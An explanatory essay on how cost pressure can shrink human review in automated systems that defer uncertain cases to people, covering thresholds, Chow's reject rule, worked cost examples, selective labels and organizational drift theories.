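# How cost pressure shrinks human review in systems that defer uncertain cases to people

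## How automated systems send uncertain cases to people

Organizations that decide millions of cases, such as social media platforms, payment companies and insurers, usually split the work between software and people. A model, a program that has learned patterns from past cases, gives each new case a score. The system acts alone if the score is clear enough, and otherwise a person decides. Engineers call this handover "deferral", and the idea predates modern AI. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that prediction with a "reject option" was already about 60 years old.

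Sending only uncertain cases to people lets a small staff concentrate on the hard ones. A setting in the system controls how large that staff has to be. An operator who wants to spend less on reviewers can change this setting or save the same money in less visible ways. The worry is that people will then review a shrinking share of cases while mistakes increase.

### A post, a payment and a claim

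When a Facebook post looks like hate speech, one model predicts whether it breaks the rules, and a separate system then deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a human review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). According to Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), the usual rule for choosing among such actions uses two fixed thresholds on the post's estimated harmfulness. The rule treats both very high and very low scores as confident, so the system removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and queues the rest for human review. Reviewers' time does the most good on these borderline posts because the model is most likely to be wrong about them, at least if all types of post are about equally unpredictable.

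Meta (2024) ranks posts awaiting review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, rather than by order of arrival. Some ranking is unavoidable at Facebook's scale. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, gives payments a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the system by default treats a score of 75 or more as high risk and blocks the payment. A score from 65 to 74 means "elevated" risk. Stripe lets these payments through, and on some plans also puts them in a queue that the merchant can review. Merchants can also set their own threshold for blocking suspected fraud and test it on their own payments before applying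 it, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*.

Private contractors process claims for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. They run the claims through "edits", coded rules that compare, for instance, the diagnosis with the procedure billed. Under the *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of the program, an edit can pay a claim automatically, deny it automatically, or suspend it until a trained clinician or claims analyst has looked at it. Edits are rules rather than a learned score, but the three possible outcomes are the same. CMS says the volume of claims "doesn't allow for review of every claim", so contractors focus their reviews where the most money is at risk.

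Private health insurers use learned models for similar work, and they seem more willing to automate approvals than denials. US state regulators surveyed 93 of these insurers. For individual plans, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) counts 52 with AI for approving prior authorizations (the insurer's consent before a treatment) and nine with AI for denying them. These counts may include planned systems.

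### What happens to a case that nobody reviews

Every such system has a default for the cases that people do not reach, and that default determines who is harmed when review shrinks. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes two moderation designs in which the model's mistakes have opposite effects. In the first, which handles posts that users have reported, the model removes posts it classifies as harmful with high confidence and leaves the rest to moderators, so its mistakes take down harmless posts. In the second, which handles all new posts, those the model classifies as harmless with high confidence skip review, so its mistakes leave harmful posts up.

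Less human review means more wrongful action in some systems and more missed harm in others. If no merchant reviews a payment with an elevated risk score, the payment goes through, and somebody loses money if it was fraudulent. A suspended Medicare claim waits for review, so a contractor without the staff to clear the backlog would have to let it grow or write rules that pay or deny more claims outright.

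### Coverage, selective risk and the error rate at the margin

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides without a person, and the deferral rate is the share it sends to people. At 90% coverage, people see one case in ten. The confidence threshold determines both rates, because the system decides only the cases where its confidence is above the threshold and defers the rest.

Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system decides alone. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats it as the risk of a "silent" failure, since no person stands between the error and its effect. It is an average, though, and an average over many easy cases can hide a bad result on a few hard ones. To judge a change in the threshold one needs the marginal error rate, which is the error rate among only those cases that the change newly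 hands to the system:

marginal error rate = (new coverage × new selective risk − old coverage × old selective risk) ÷ (new coverage − old coverage)

An experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv shows how far apart the two can be. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, used the strength of its top answer as the confidence score, and set a series of increasingly loose thresholds. Then they measured coverage and errors on about 5,000 other images. The first two columns below show their rounded measurements, and the third is calculated from the unrounded figures using the formula.

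| Coverage | Selective risk | Marginal error rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

Take the first step, per 10,000 images. The strict threshold lets the network decide 7,856 of them, with about 72 errors. The next one lets it decide 8,466, with about 126 errors. So the extra 610 images brought 54 extra errors, or roughly 9%, while selective risk rose by barely half a percentage point. By the bottom row the overall figure is still only 5.7%, yet the network is getting about half of the newly accepted images wrong. (That last step involves fewer than 100 images, so "half" is approximate.)

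An operator can set the threshold in two ways. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes fixing a maximum error rate and then maximizing coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, from fixing the coverage and then minimizing the error rate. An operator who starts from a reviewer budget has in effect fixed the coverage and must accept the error rate that results.

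Sending uncertain cases to people works well only if the model gives its lowest confidence scores to the cases it is most likely to get wrong. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, human review helped more when confidence scores better separated a model's errors from its correct decisions. If a model often assigns high confidence to its mistakes, it will send people the wrong cases at any threshold.

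### Asking whether the person would do better

A fixed threshold defers cases based only on the model's uncertainty, even though the reviewer would do no better on some of them. Learning to defer, a method Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also accounts for how well the reviewer is likely to do. As Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, two networks train together, one to decide cases and one to choose who decides. When the system keeps a case, training penalizes the model's error. When it defers, training penalizes the person's error and adds a fixed penalty for using the person's time. The system can then learn to keep a case that is hard for the model if it is just as hard for people, and to defer an easier one that people would judge more accurately.

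There is a principled reason for less human review when an automated system makes fewer errors than reviewers on the same cases. For example, a 9% error rate on newly automated cases would be an improvement if reviewers got 12% of them wrong.

Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires a human decision on every case in the training set. This data is hard to get because fraud analysts, for example, may review about 5% of purchases, and those are the ones that were hardest for the model rather than a random sample. Joint training also makes the model specialize in the cases it is likely to keep, which makes it useless on those it is likely to pass on. If a company later loses reviewers, its model will be unfit for the cases they used to handle.

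The basic method also doesn't account for how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng add a queue, and their system defers a post only if the expected harm of leaving it to the model outweighs the delay that one more post would cause for the rest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models that can call on a limited number of experts, making the penalty for deferring a question depend on how busy the experts are. According to Lykouris and Weng, most moderation systems in use still run on fixed thresholds.

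### Four ways the human share can fall

The simplest way to reduce human review is to loosen the confidence threshold, which raises coverage, the share of cases the system decides automatically. If the system has two thresholds, the operator can loosen one to approve more cases automatically or the other to block more. How far to loosen a threshold depends on what a review costs compared with an error.

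An operator can also leave the thresholds alone and cap the length of the review queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its review work, in which maximum queue size is an adjustable setting alongside the automation thresholds. In one example, moving a queue of posts to a review center in Texas raised the share of reviewers' hours in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. Waits can grow this sharply when reviewers have almost no spare time, and a cap keeps them down. But cases that arrive when the queue is full get the default treatment, whatever it is, even though nobody has concluded that the model handles them well.

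The operator can also replace the reviewer with a second AI system. The first model still flags its uncertain cases and passes them on, and the operator may still count them as "escalated" in internal reports, but no person looks at them. Deferral means sending a case to a person, so these cases should be counted in coverage, not as deferrals.

Keeping every case in the human queue but cutting the time for each to a few seconds is the change that is hardest to see from outside, because the deferral rate stays the same. It reduces effective review, meaning review by a person who has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. Speed alone does not prove that review has become a formality, since Makhijani and colleagues report that moderation jobs properly take anything from a few seconds to many minutes. Outcomes are better evidence. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained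 Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that a human checkpoint is not enough by itself to show that a system is safe, and proposes that operators separately count the machine errors a reviewer corrects, the machine errors the reviewer accepts, the correct results the reviewer needlessly changes, and the unclear cases the reviewer escalates. If a reviewer agrees with the machine 99% of the time, the machine may be excellent or the reviewer may have no time to read, and only a check against the right answers can show which.

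### Telling coverage creep from a justified rise

Coverage should rise when models improve, and operators can reasonably welcome the saving. Coverage creep is a rise in coverage driven by cost or workload, without matching evidence that the system decides the newly automated cases well enough. A rise is justified if someone measured those cases and found that the system decided them at least as well as before.

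"Before" means the review that people actually gave those cases, including its mistakes and delays. Son and colleagues similarly propose that automated decisions should at least match human precision, which is how often moderators are right when they take a given action. Moderation companies also claim to follow a similar standard. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises to switch to AI only where it has consistently outperformed existing systems in all tests.

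However, the network and the reviewers must be compared on the right cases. Suppose that people sorting the photographs in the table made errors on 3% of them overall. A network with 89.7% coverage and 2.6% selective risk would have a lower error rate, even though it gets 22% of the most recently added images wrong. Only the reviewers' error rate on those same images could show whether handing them to the network was a mistake. Operators also need to set their acceptance limits before they look at the test results, as Lonkar insists, because limits do little if anyone can relax them afterwards.

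*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes an operating rule for fraud screening that requires evidence before automation. A fraud score ranks payments by suspicion, but in Deng's view the score alone does not justify acting on them automatically. People check a random sample of payments, including ones the system would decide alone, and the system may automate only the score ranges where recent checks show few enough errors. Analysts handle everything else. In a simulation on one public payment dataset, the rule allowed 84.4% of cases to be automated and left 15.6% to people. The random checks raised people's total workload to 24.1%, so an operator could save time by skipping them.

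## Where a cost-minimizing operator sets the threshold

Deng's rule permits automation where recent checks show few enough errors, but it doesn't define how few is enough. For an operator who wants to minimize total costs, that depends on what an error costs, what a review costs and how often reviewers are wrong. The reasoning goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, such as the numerals on bank checks. Chow's two papers on the subject, from 1957 and 1970, appear in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection of early work in the field.

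### Chow's rule

A badly printed character produces an ambiguous signal, and Chow's machine could either name the character or reject it. Chow's 1957 paper gave every result a cost, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. (The cost of a misreading could vary, since taking a four for an asterisk may matter less than taking it for a nine.) The best machine takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost. The 1970 paper reduced this to a single number, t. The machine should reject a character when its most likely reading has a probability of more than t of being wrong, where

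t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If correct readings cost nothing, the threshold t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. So if a rejection costs a twentieth as much as an error, a cost-minimizing operator rejects any reading with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Chow gave rejections a flat price, to cover a rescan or a manual inspection. But people make mistakes too, and the price has to include them. Write C for the cost of an error, c for the cost of one review, p for the probability that the machine gets this case wrong, and h for the probability that a reviewer does. Leaving the case to the machine costs Cp on average. Sending it to a person costs c for the review plus Ch for the reviewer's own mistakes. The operator saves money by deferring when

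Cp > c + Ch, which is the same as p > h + c/C

A case goes to a person when the chance of machine error is above a cut-off of h + c/C. If the system's confidence is accurate, its confidence threshold is one minus this cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.06, for example, the system decides alone when it is at least 94% confident.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses a rule of this kind and also separates false alarms from misses. If the two cost different amounts, each needs its own cut-off. Suppose a review costs $2, wrongly blocking a payment costs $20, letting a fraud through costs $200, and reviewers never err. The system should then defer a block if it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and an approval if it has more than a 1% chance. The example below uses one cost for all errors.

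### A worked example with a million cases

A hypothetical operator has 1,000,000 cases in four groups, from easy to hard. A review costs $2, and reviewers get 2% of cases wrong in every group. Each error does $50 of damage across everyone it harms. The third column below shows the average damage a review prevents, $50 × (p − h). The last column shows this amount for an operator who bears only $10 of the $50.

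| Cases | Machine error rate | Damage prevented per review | Operator's share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 0.5% | −$0.75 | −$0.15 |
| 150,000 | 8% | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| 100,000 | 15% | $6.50 | $1.30 |
| 50,000 | 30% | $14.00 | $2.80 |

A review is worth buying if it prevents more than $2 of damage, so an operator who bears the full $50 cost of each error reviews the last three groups. The formula gives the same answer, with a cut-off of 0.02 + 2/50 = 0.06. Reviewers see 300,000 cases, and coverage is 70%. The machine makes 3,500 errors and the reviewers make 6,000, for a total of 9,500.

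If the operator bears $10 per error and the other $40 falls on customers, claimants or users, the cut-off rises to 0.02 + 2/10 = 0.22, and only the hardest 50,000 cases still go to people. Coverage is 95%. The machine makes 30,500 errors and the reviewers make 1,000, for a total of 31,500.

The operator's spending on reviews falls from $600,000 to $100,000, a saving of $500,000. The 22,000 extra errors cost the operator $220,000, so it gains $280,000 overall. Those errors cost everyone else 22,000 × $40, or $880,000. All parties together are $600,000 worse off.

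The operator in this example has made no mistake. The two cases differ only in who pays for the errors. The model is the same, its probabilities are accurate, and the reviewers are equally good.

### Why the average looks better than the margin

Selective risk in the example rises from 0.5% to about 3.2%, because the machine gets 10.8% of the 250,000 newly automated cases wrong. That is 27,000 errors, compared with the 5,000 that people used to make on the same cases. An operator could still report the change as a fall in the accuracy of automated decisions from 99.5% to 96.8%, which may sound tolerable for a system that needs so much less labor.

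Chow showed in 1970 that at a threshold of t, rejecting one percentage point fewer cases adds about t percentage points of errors. Every accepted case has an error probability of t or less, so their average error rate can't exceed t and is usually well below it. In the example, the last group the operator automated has an error rate of 15%, but the 700,000 easy cases pull the average down to 3.2%.

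Errors also rise faster as the system handles a larger share of cases, as they did in the photograph experiment. An operator who automates the easiest cases first will see almost no harm, and may take that as evidence that the next step is safe too.

Chow knew that errors are hard to count because someone has to inspect the decisions to find them, whereas rejections are already recorded. The 1970 paper gave a formula that avoids this inspection by deriving the error rate from how the rejection rate changes as the threshold moves. In the example, this amounts to adding up the expected errors in each automated group (3,500, 12,000 and 15,000). But the formula only works if the model's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors,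 and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

### Who pays for an error

The table below applies the same rule to four other values of the operator's share of the $50. The last column adds the cost of reviews to the full $50 for each error, whoever pays it.

| Operator's cost per error | Cut-off | Coverage | Selective risk | All errors, machine and human | Cost to all parties |
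|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.06 | 70% | 0.5% | 9,500 | $1,075,000 |
| $20 | 0.12 | 85% | 1.8% | 18,500 | $1,225,000 |
| $10 | 0.22 | 95% | 3.2% | 31,500 | $1,675,000 |
| $5 | 0.42 | 100% | 4.6% | 45,500 | $2,275,000 |

At $5 per error, human review disappears altogether, because even on the hardest cases it saves the operator only $1.40. On the other hand, the operator need not bear the whole $50 to behave as if it did. Anything above about $33 leads to the same 70% coverage, so a fine, a refund rule or legal liability could fix the problem without matching the damage exactly. (The steps are this coarse because the example has only four groups. With a smooth range of cases, every dollar would move the cut-off a little.)

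Some errors may even benefit the operator. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals and wins, while one that wrongly pays a claim loses the full amount. Yet in the survey by US state regulators, far more insurers reported using AI for approvals than for denials, although claim payments alone would give them reason to automate denials freely and check approvals carefully. Lawsuits, regulation and reputation presumably make a wrongful denial more expensive than the claims account shows. C has to include those costs too, and an outsider will rarely know how large they are.

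### A review budget sets the threshold too

An operator who sets the reviewer budget first doesn't have to calculate a threshold, because the number of cases the reviewers can handle determines it.

Suppose the operator in the example bears the full $50 but has staff for only 50,000 reviews. The best use of them is on the 30% group. Coverage is then 95%, exactly as it was for the operator who bore $10. One more review would go to a case with a 15% error rate, where it would prevent $6.50 of damage for $2, a net gain of $4.50. Economists call this the shadow price of the scarce resource, meaning what one more unit of it would be worth. With λ for the shadow price, the rule becomes

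Cp > c + λ + Ch

With λ at $4.50, the cut-off is 0.02 + 6.50/50 = 0.15, which is the highest error rate among the cases that people no longer review. If there are enough reviewers for every case worth reviewing, λ is zero and the original rule applies.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that under a cap on the share of cases people can take, the best policy is to defer a case when the machine's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a certain threshold. The cap determines the threshold, which is zero without a cap. The model doesn't include wages, so the threshold comes entirely from the limit on human capacity. *UtilityBench* (2026) has a parallel result for language models that refuse questions they could have answered. Refusals lead to follow-up requests, and a fixed capacity for handling those requests is equivalent to a constant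 penalty on each unnecessary refusal.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three ways to set up the problem: put a price on rejection, fix a maximum selective risk, or fix a minimum coverage. All three have the same kind of solution, a threshold on the expected loss of each case. (Cases exactly at the threshold may need a lottery. With 100,000 reviews in the example, half of the 15% group would get one, and it makes no difference which half.)

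One can therefore infer from a budget the price an operator implicitly puts on an error. In the example, an operator who fixes coverage at 95% is acting as though an error costs between $7 and $15, even if nobody in the organization ever named a figure. If an error actually costs $50, the budget is too small. A high shadow price is reasonable during a sudden surge, when nobody can hire fast enough, but one that lasts for years is the operator's choice.

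Under a fixed budget, the threshold also shifts as volume grows. Suppose the operator starts with the right number of staff for 300,000 reviews, and then the number of cases doubles to 2,000,000 with the same mix. The groups with 30% and 15% error rates now fill the whole review queue, so the machine decides all 300,000 cases with an 8% error rate. Coverage rises from 70% to 85% and selective risk from 0.5% to 1.8%, even though the operator hasn't changed any settings or cut staff.

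If an operator cuts the least useful reviews first, each further cut costs more than the last. This is because review capacity has diminishing returns. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* includes a proof of this. In the example, the first 150,000 reviews cut had each prevented $3 of damage, the next 100,000 had each prevented $6.50, and the final 50,000 had each prevented $14.

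The right cost to assign to a deferral changes from day to day with staffing and volume. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object to methods that build a constant cost of deferral into the model during training, since experts work different schedules and take days off. Their method assigns cases together, using the reviewers' workload limits at the time the cases arrive. In Lykouris and Weng's moderation system, the cost of adding a post to the review queue rises with the number of similar posts already waiting.

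### When the rule favors more automation

The same formula can justify higher coverage even for an operator who bears the whole cost of every error. Reviewers get 2% of the 700,000 easy cases wrong, while the machine gets only 0.5% wrong. Sending those cases to reviewers would cost $1.4 million and add 10,500 errors, so no value of C could justify it.

A better model extends this to harder cases. Suppose an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate on the 8% group to 4%. That is below the cut-off of 0.06, so the operator should automate those 150,000 cases, and all parties together save $150,000. But the total number of errors rises by 3,000, because people would have got only 2% wrong. Between 2% and 6%, the cost rule permits automation that makes decisions worse, because the reviews cost more than the damage they prevent. Anyone who thinks automated decisions should be at least as good as human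 ones will reject this, though the two standards agree when the machine's error rate is below 2%. Requiring automation to match human accuracy seems the better standard for a wrongly denied medical treatment, but probably not for a delayed parcel.

A model's higher average accuracy alone doesn't justify removing human reviewers. Okati and colleagues proved that if people are more accurate than the model on any identifiable group of cases, some division of the work has a lower error rate than full automation. When people's advantage on those cases is small, full automation can still be justified because review may cost more than the errors it prevents.

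Higher coverage can also improve the reviews that remain. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) starts from a fixed budget of human effort, which an organization could spread evenly over all cases. If the algorithm instead handles the cases where it is relatively strong, people can spend more effort on the others. The aim is to do better than both full automation and an even spread of human effort. The gain depends on the organization using the freed hours for the hard cases rather than cutting those hours.

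Poor reviewers also strengthen the case for automation. If h in the example were 12% instead of 2%, the cut-off would be 0.16, and even an operator bearing the full $50 would automate the 15% group. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that when only accuracy matters, the break-even point for a reviewer's accuracy is the model's accuracy on the same deferred cases. In its environmental case study, the formula put that point at 93.05%, and the measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

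However, h depends partly on the operator. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as changing with the number of cases they have already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. An operator who ignores such limits, or cuts the time for each case, may raise the reviewers' error rate and so make replacing them the better choice under the formula. In the example, the best policy costs all parties a total of $1,925,000 when reviewers are wrong 12% of the time and $1,075,000 when they are wrong 2% of the time. Better working conditions would therefore be worth up to $850,000, and a fair test of automation has to include that option.

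Waiting can also do harm, since a post that incites violence keeps getting views while it is in the queue, and a customer with a blocked payment may go elsewhere. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) assumes that a waiting post does harm in proportion to its views, which are hard to predict. If the wait adds $3 of damage per case, the cut-off in the example moves from 0.06 to 0.12, and the 8% group should go to the machine. Lykouris and Weng proved that, in the worst case, relying only on AI or only on people causes avoidable losses that grow in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. With their mixed policy, the losses grow only with the square root of that time. But delay, like fatigue, depends on staffing, and if an operator lets the queue grow, the formula will assign more of it to the machine.

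Finally, some of the work is distressing. Watching violent videos all day may harm a moderator in ways that the wage doesn't cover, and this harm belongs in c along with the pay. If it came to $3 per case, it would move the cut-off as far as the delay did. Here the operator's incentives can fail in the opposite direction, because an operator that ignores this harm will underestimate the cost of a review and send people cases that the machine should have taken.

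## Why errors from a loosened threshold can go unnoticed

A cost-minimizing operator needs to know how often the machine and the reviewers are wrong. In practice, the operator learns this from past cases, and often the only ones with a known right answer are those that people checked. Cutting reviews therefore also reduces the evidence about errors, which could lead to further cuts.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

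Lakkaraju and colleagues named this evidence problem in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded right answer for a case, and these labels are selective because an earlier decision determined which of them exist. Medical researchers already knew a closely related problem as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors confirm a disease only in patients they select for the definitive test, estimates of how accurately they diagnose it can be wrong.

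In the bail example, releasing a defendant reveals the outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. Human review matters more where only an investigation can establish the truth. Insurance fraud is one such case, according to Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome becomes known only if a person decides a call deserves follow-up.

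### A fraud system, year by year

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year. Its model gives 2,000 of them a high fraud score, and 30% of these are fraudulent. Another 8,000 get a medium score (5% fraudulent), and 90,000 get a low one (0.5%). In year 1, investigators check every claim with a high or medium score, and we assume they make no mistakes. In year 2, the insurer loosens the threshold and pays medium-score claims automatically. In year 3, fraudsters have worked out what gets through, and the fraud rate in the medium group doubles to 10%.

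| Year | Claims investigated | Frauds found | Investigations that find fraud | Fraudulent claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 450 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 850 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 1,250 |

The insurer can see every column except the last. After the cut, investigations look three times as productive. The insurer finds 400 fewer frauds, which a manager could take as a loss or as a sign that fraud is declining. The surge in year 3 does not appear in the records. Selective risk has risen from 0.5% to about 1.3%, but the insurer knows of no errors among automatic payments in any of the three years, because nobody looks for them.

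The insurer then retrains the model. If the insurer labels every paid claim as honest, the new training data will contain 1,250 mislabeled frauds, 800 of them medium-score claims. The retrained model will therefore underestimate the risk of medium-score claims, and probably also of some high-score claims that resemble them. Some of those high-score claims will no longer be investigated, so coverage will rise again even though the threshold has not changed.

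The insurer could instead train the model only on investigated claims, but then it would have no recent examples from the medium group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that a model can only extrapolate to such cases, and may be wrong. It is also impossible to measure how accurate people or machines are on cases without labels.

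Revelas and colleagues studied this second approach. They proved that the usual formula for updating a model stays correct even when the insurer uses the model to pick which claims to investigate, as long as the choice depends only on what the insurer already knows. But investigators never see some of the claims the model needs to learn from. In their simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted fraud probability could leave the model's estimates wrong no matter how many claims it processed. Picking claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked, seemed to correct these errors over time.

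A good test score doesn't rule the problem out if the test labels come from the old system. In one task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on business data, the agent had to find order thieves among 308 couriers whom a risk engine had warned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a suggestion in its prompt and used the engine's earlier decisions as part of its labels. Its model scored 0.932 against them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But the labels were reliable in only one direction, so the score partly measured how well the model imitated the engine. (Astra noted that they were not independent proof of intent.)

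Automatic monitoring can also miss these errors. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a monitor without labels can detect only changes in the incoming cases. It could detect that claims are getting larger, but not that claims that look the same as last year's are now more often fraudulent.

### Why the first loosening is the easiest to check

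The insurer could have tested its first step properly using its records from year 1. Investigators had checked every claim in the medium group that year and found that 5% were fraudulent, which is the marginal error rate of automating those claims. After the change, investigators no longer checked the whole group, so the insurer had less information about it.

An operator's past data becomes outdated. Deng proves that no amount of it can guarantee a limit on the current error rate without some assumption about how fast unchecked outcomes change. The proof uses two hypothetical worlds that match on everything the operator has observed. Every current automated decision is right in one world and wrong in the other, yet the operator would act identically in both. Evidence is also less useful when it arrives late. In Deng's tests on cryptocurrency transactions, delaying the outcomes by seven time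 steps cut the share of cases the system had enough evidence to automate from 75.3% to 42.4%.

In other systems, even the first step is hard to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. If the AI system rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, repayment records showed which of them was right, but if it approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no record. If such applicants make up 10% of the total, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the share of all applicants who would end up with a bad loan is uncertain by ten percentage points. Statistical adjustment can't fully remove that uncertainty if the officers relied on impressions they never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*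 (2026) likewise gives only partial answers when the person deciding had information the algorithm lacked.

### Rasmussen: drifting toward the boundary

Selective labels explain why an operator may not see the errors, but explaining why the threshold would keep moving toward fewer reviews requires looking at how organizations behave.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general model of such movement in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In the model, workers and managers have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries beyond which the business fails, the workload is unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Management pushes away from business failure, and people's wish to save effort pushes away from overwork. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and under these two pressures the variations add up to what Rasmussen calls a "systematic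 migration" toward the safety boundary.

Backup protections make this worse. When one of several defences is broken, there is no visible effect, so people don't notice that they are now relying on the others. Rasmussen's example is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules had each saved money in a different part of the operation, and none of the people who made them could see the whole operation.

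Rasmussen's model predicts that separate teams will each make small savings in a deferral system. One team might loosen the threshold because it expects reviewers to catch the worst cases by other routes, while another shortens reviews because the threshold now sends over only a manageable number of cases. Rasmussen also argues that people tend to use up any safety margin they gain, as with radar or anti-lock brakes. An operator that gets a better AI model would therefore be expected to use the improvement to raise coverage rather than to reduce errors.

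It would count against the model if coverage, the share of cases decided without human review, held steady through budget cuts, or if operators under the same cost pressure tightened thresholds about as often as they loosened them. A rise in coverage alone wouldn't confirm the model, since better technology can justify one. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. But the boundary has to be visible, and "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". An operator with selective labels learns the correct answer only for cases people review, so each cut in review leaves fewer cases for measuring errors.

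### Vaughan: when errors become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite years of damage to the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Her 1996 book popularized the term "normalization of deviance", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The term describes how an organization gradually comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal. The magazine recounts that NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because engineers kept repairing it and the shuttle kept coming back. When engineers warned about cold weather before the last launch, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that launching was unsafe.

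*System Effects*, which Vaughan wrote after the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, explains how competent people could miss the danger. Some signals were mixed, since a flight with damage might be followed by one with less. Others were weak, because they came from unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Some became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as expected. Senior reviewers had to rely on the project teams for their information, so they could miss the danger without anyone hiding it. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy".

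An operator could normalize errors in the same way by comparing each new error rate with the last accepted one. In the photograph experiment, each step added little to selective risk, but together the steps multiplied it by six. On Vaughan's account, operators will relax their acceptance limits after seeing the results and start treating a frequent type of complaint as a "known issue". Reviewers who object will have to prove harm, which is difficult when nobody collects labels on the disputed cases.

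However, Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. The theory therefore predicts drift only when the evidence is ambiguous. It implies that an operator would react quickly to a sudden surge in fraud and slowly, if at all, to a gradual rise. The theory would not describe operators who reversed a loosening even when the evidence was ambiguous, or who kept judging results by the original standard.

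Internal documents could also count against this explanation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's theory with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh the gains from breaking a safety rule against the costs. Managers who see evidence of missed cases and then stop collecting it, as happened when U.S. Bank cancelled tests of its transaction alerts, seem to fit the calculator model better than the idea that they have stopped noticing the problem.

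### Holmstrom and Milgrom: paying for what can be counted

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's limited attention, the employee will split it between two of them only when a little more effort earns the same reward on both. Paying more for the measurable task therefore draws attention away from the other. Their examples include teachers who drill students for a test at the expense of creative thinking, and factory workers who raise output by letting quality slip.

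Rewarding any one task makes less sense as the competing tasks get harder to measure. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well. An employer can also replace rewards with rules, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

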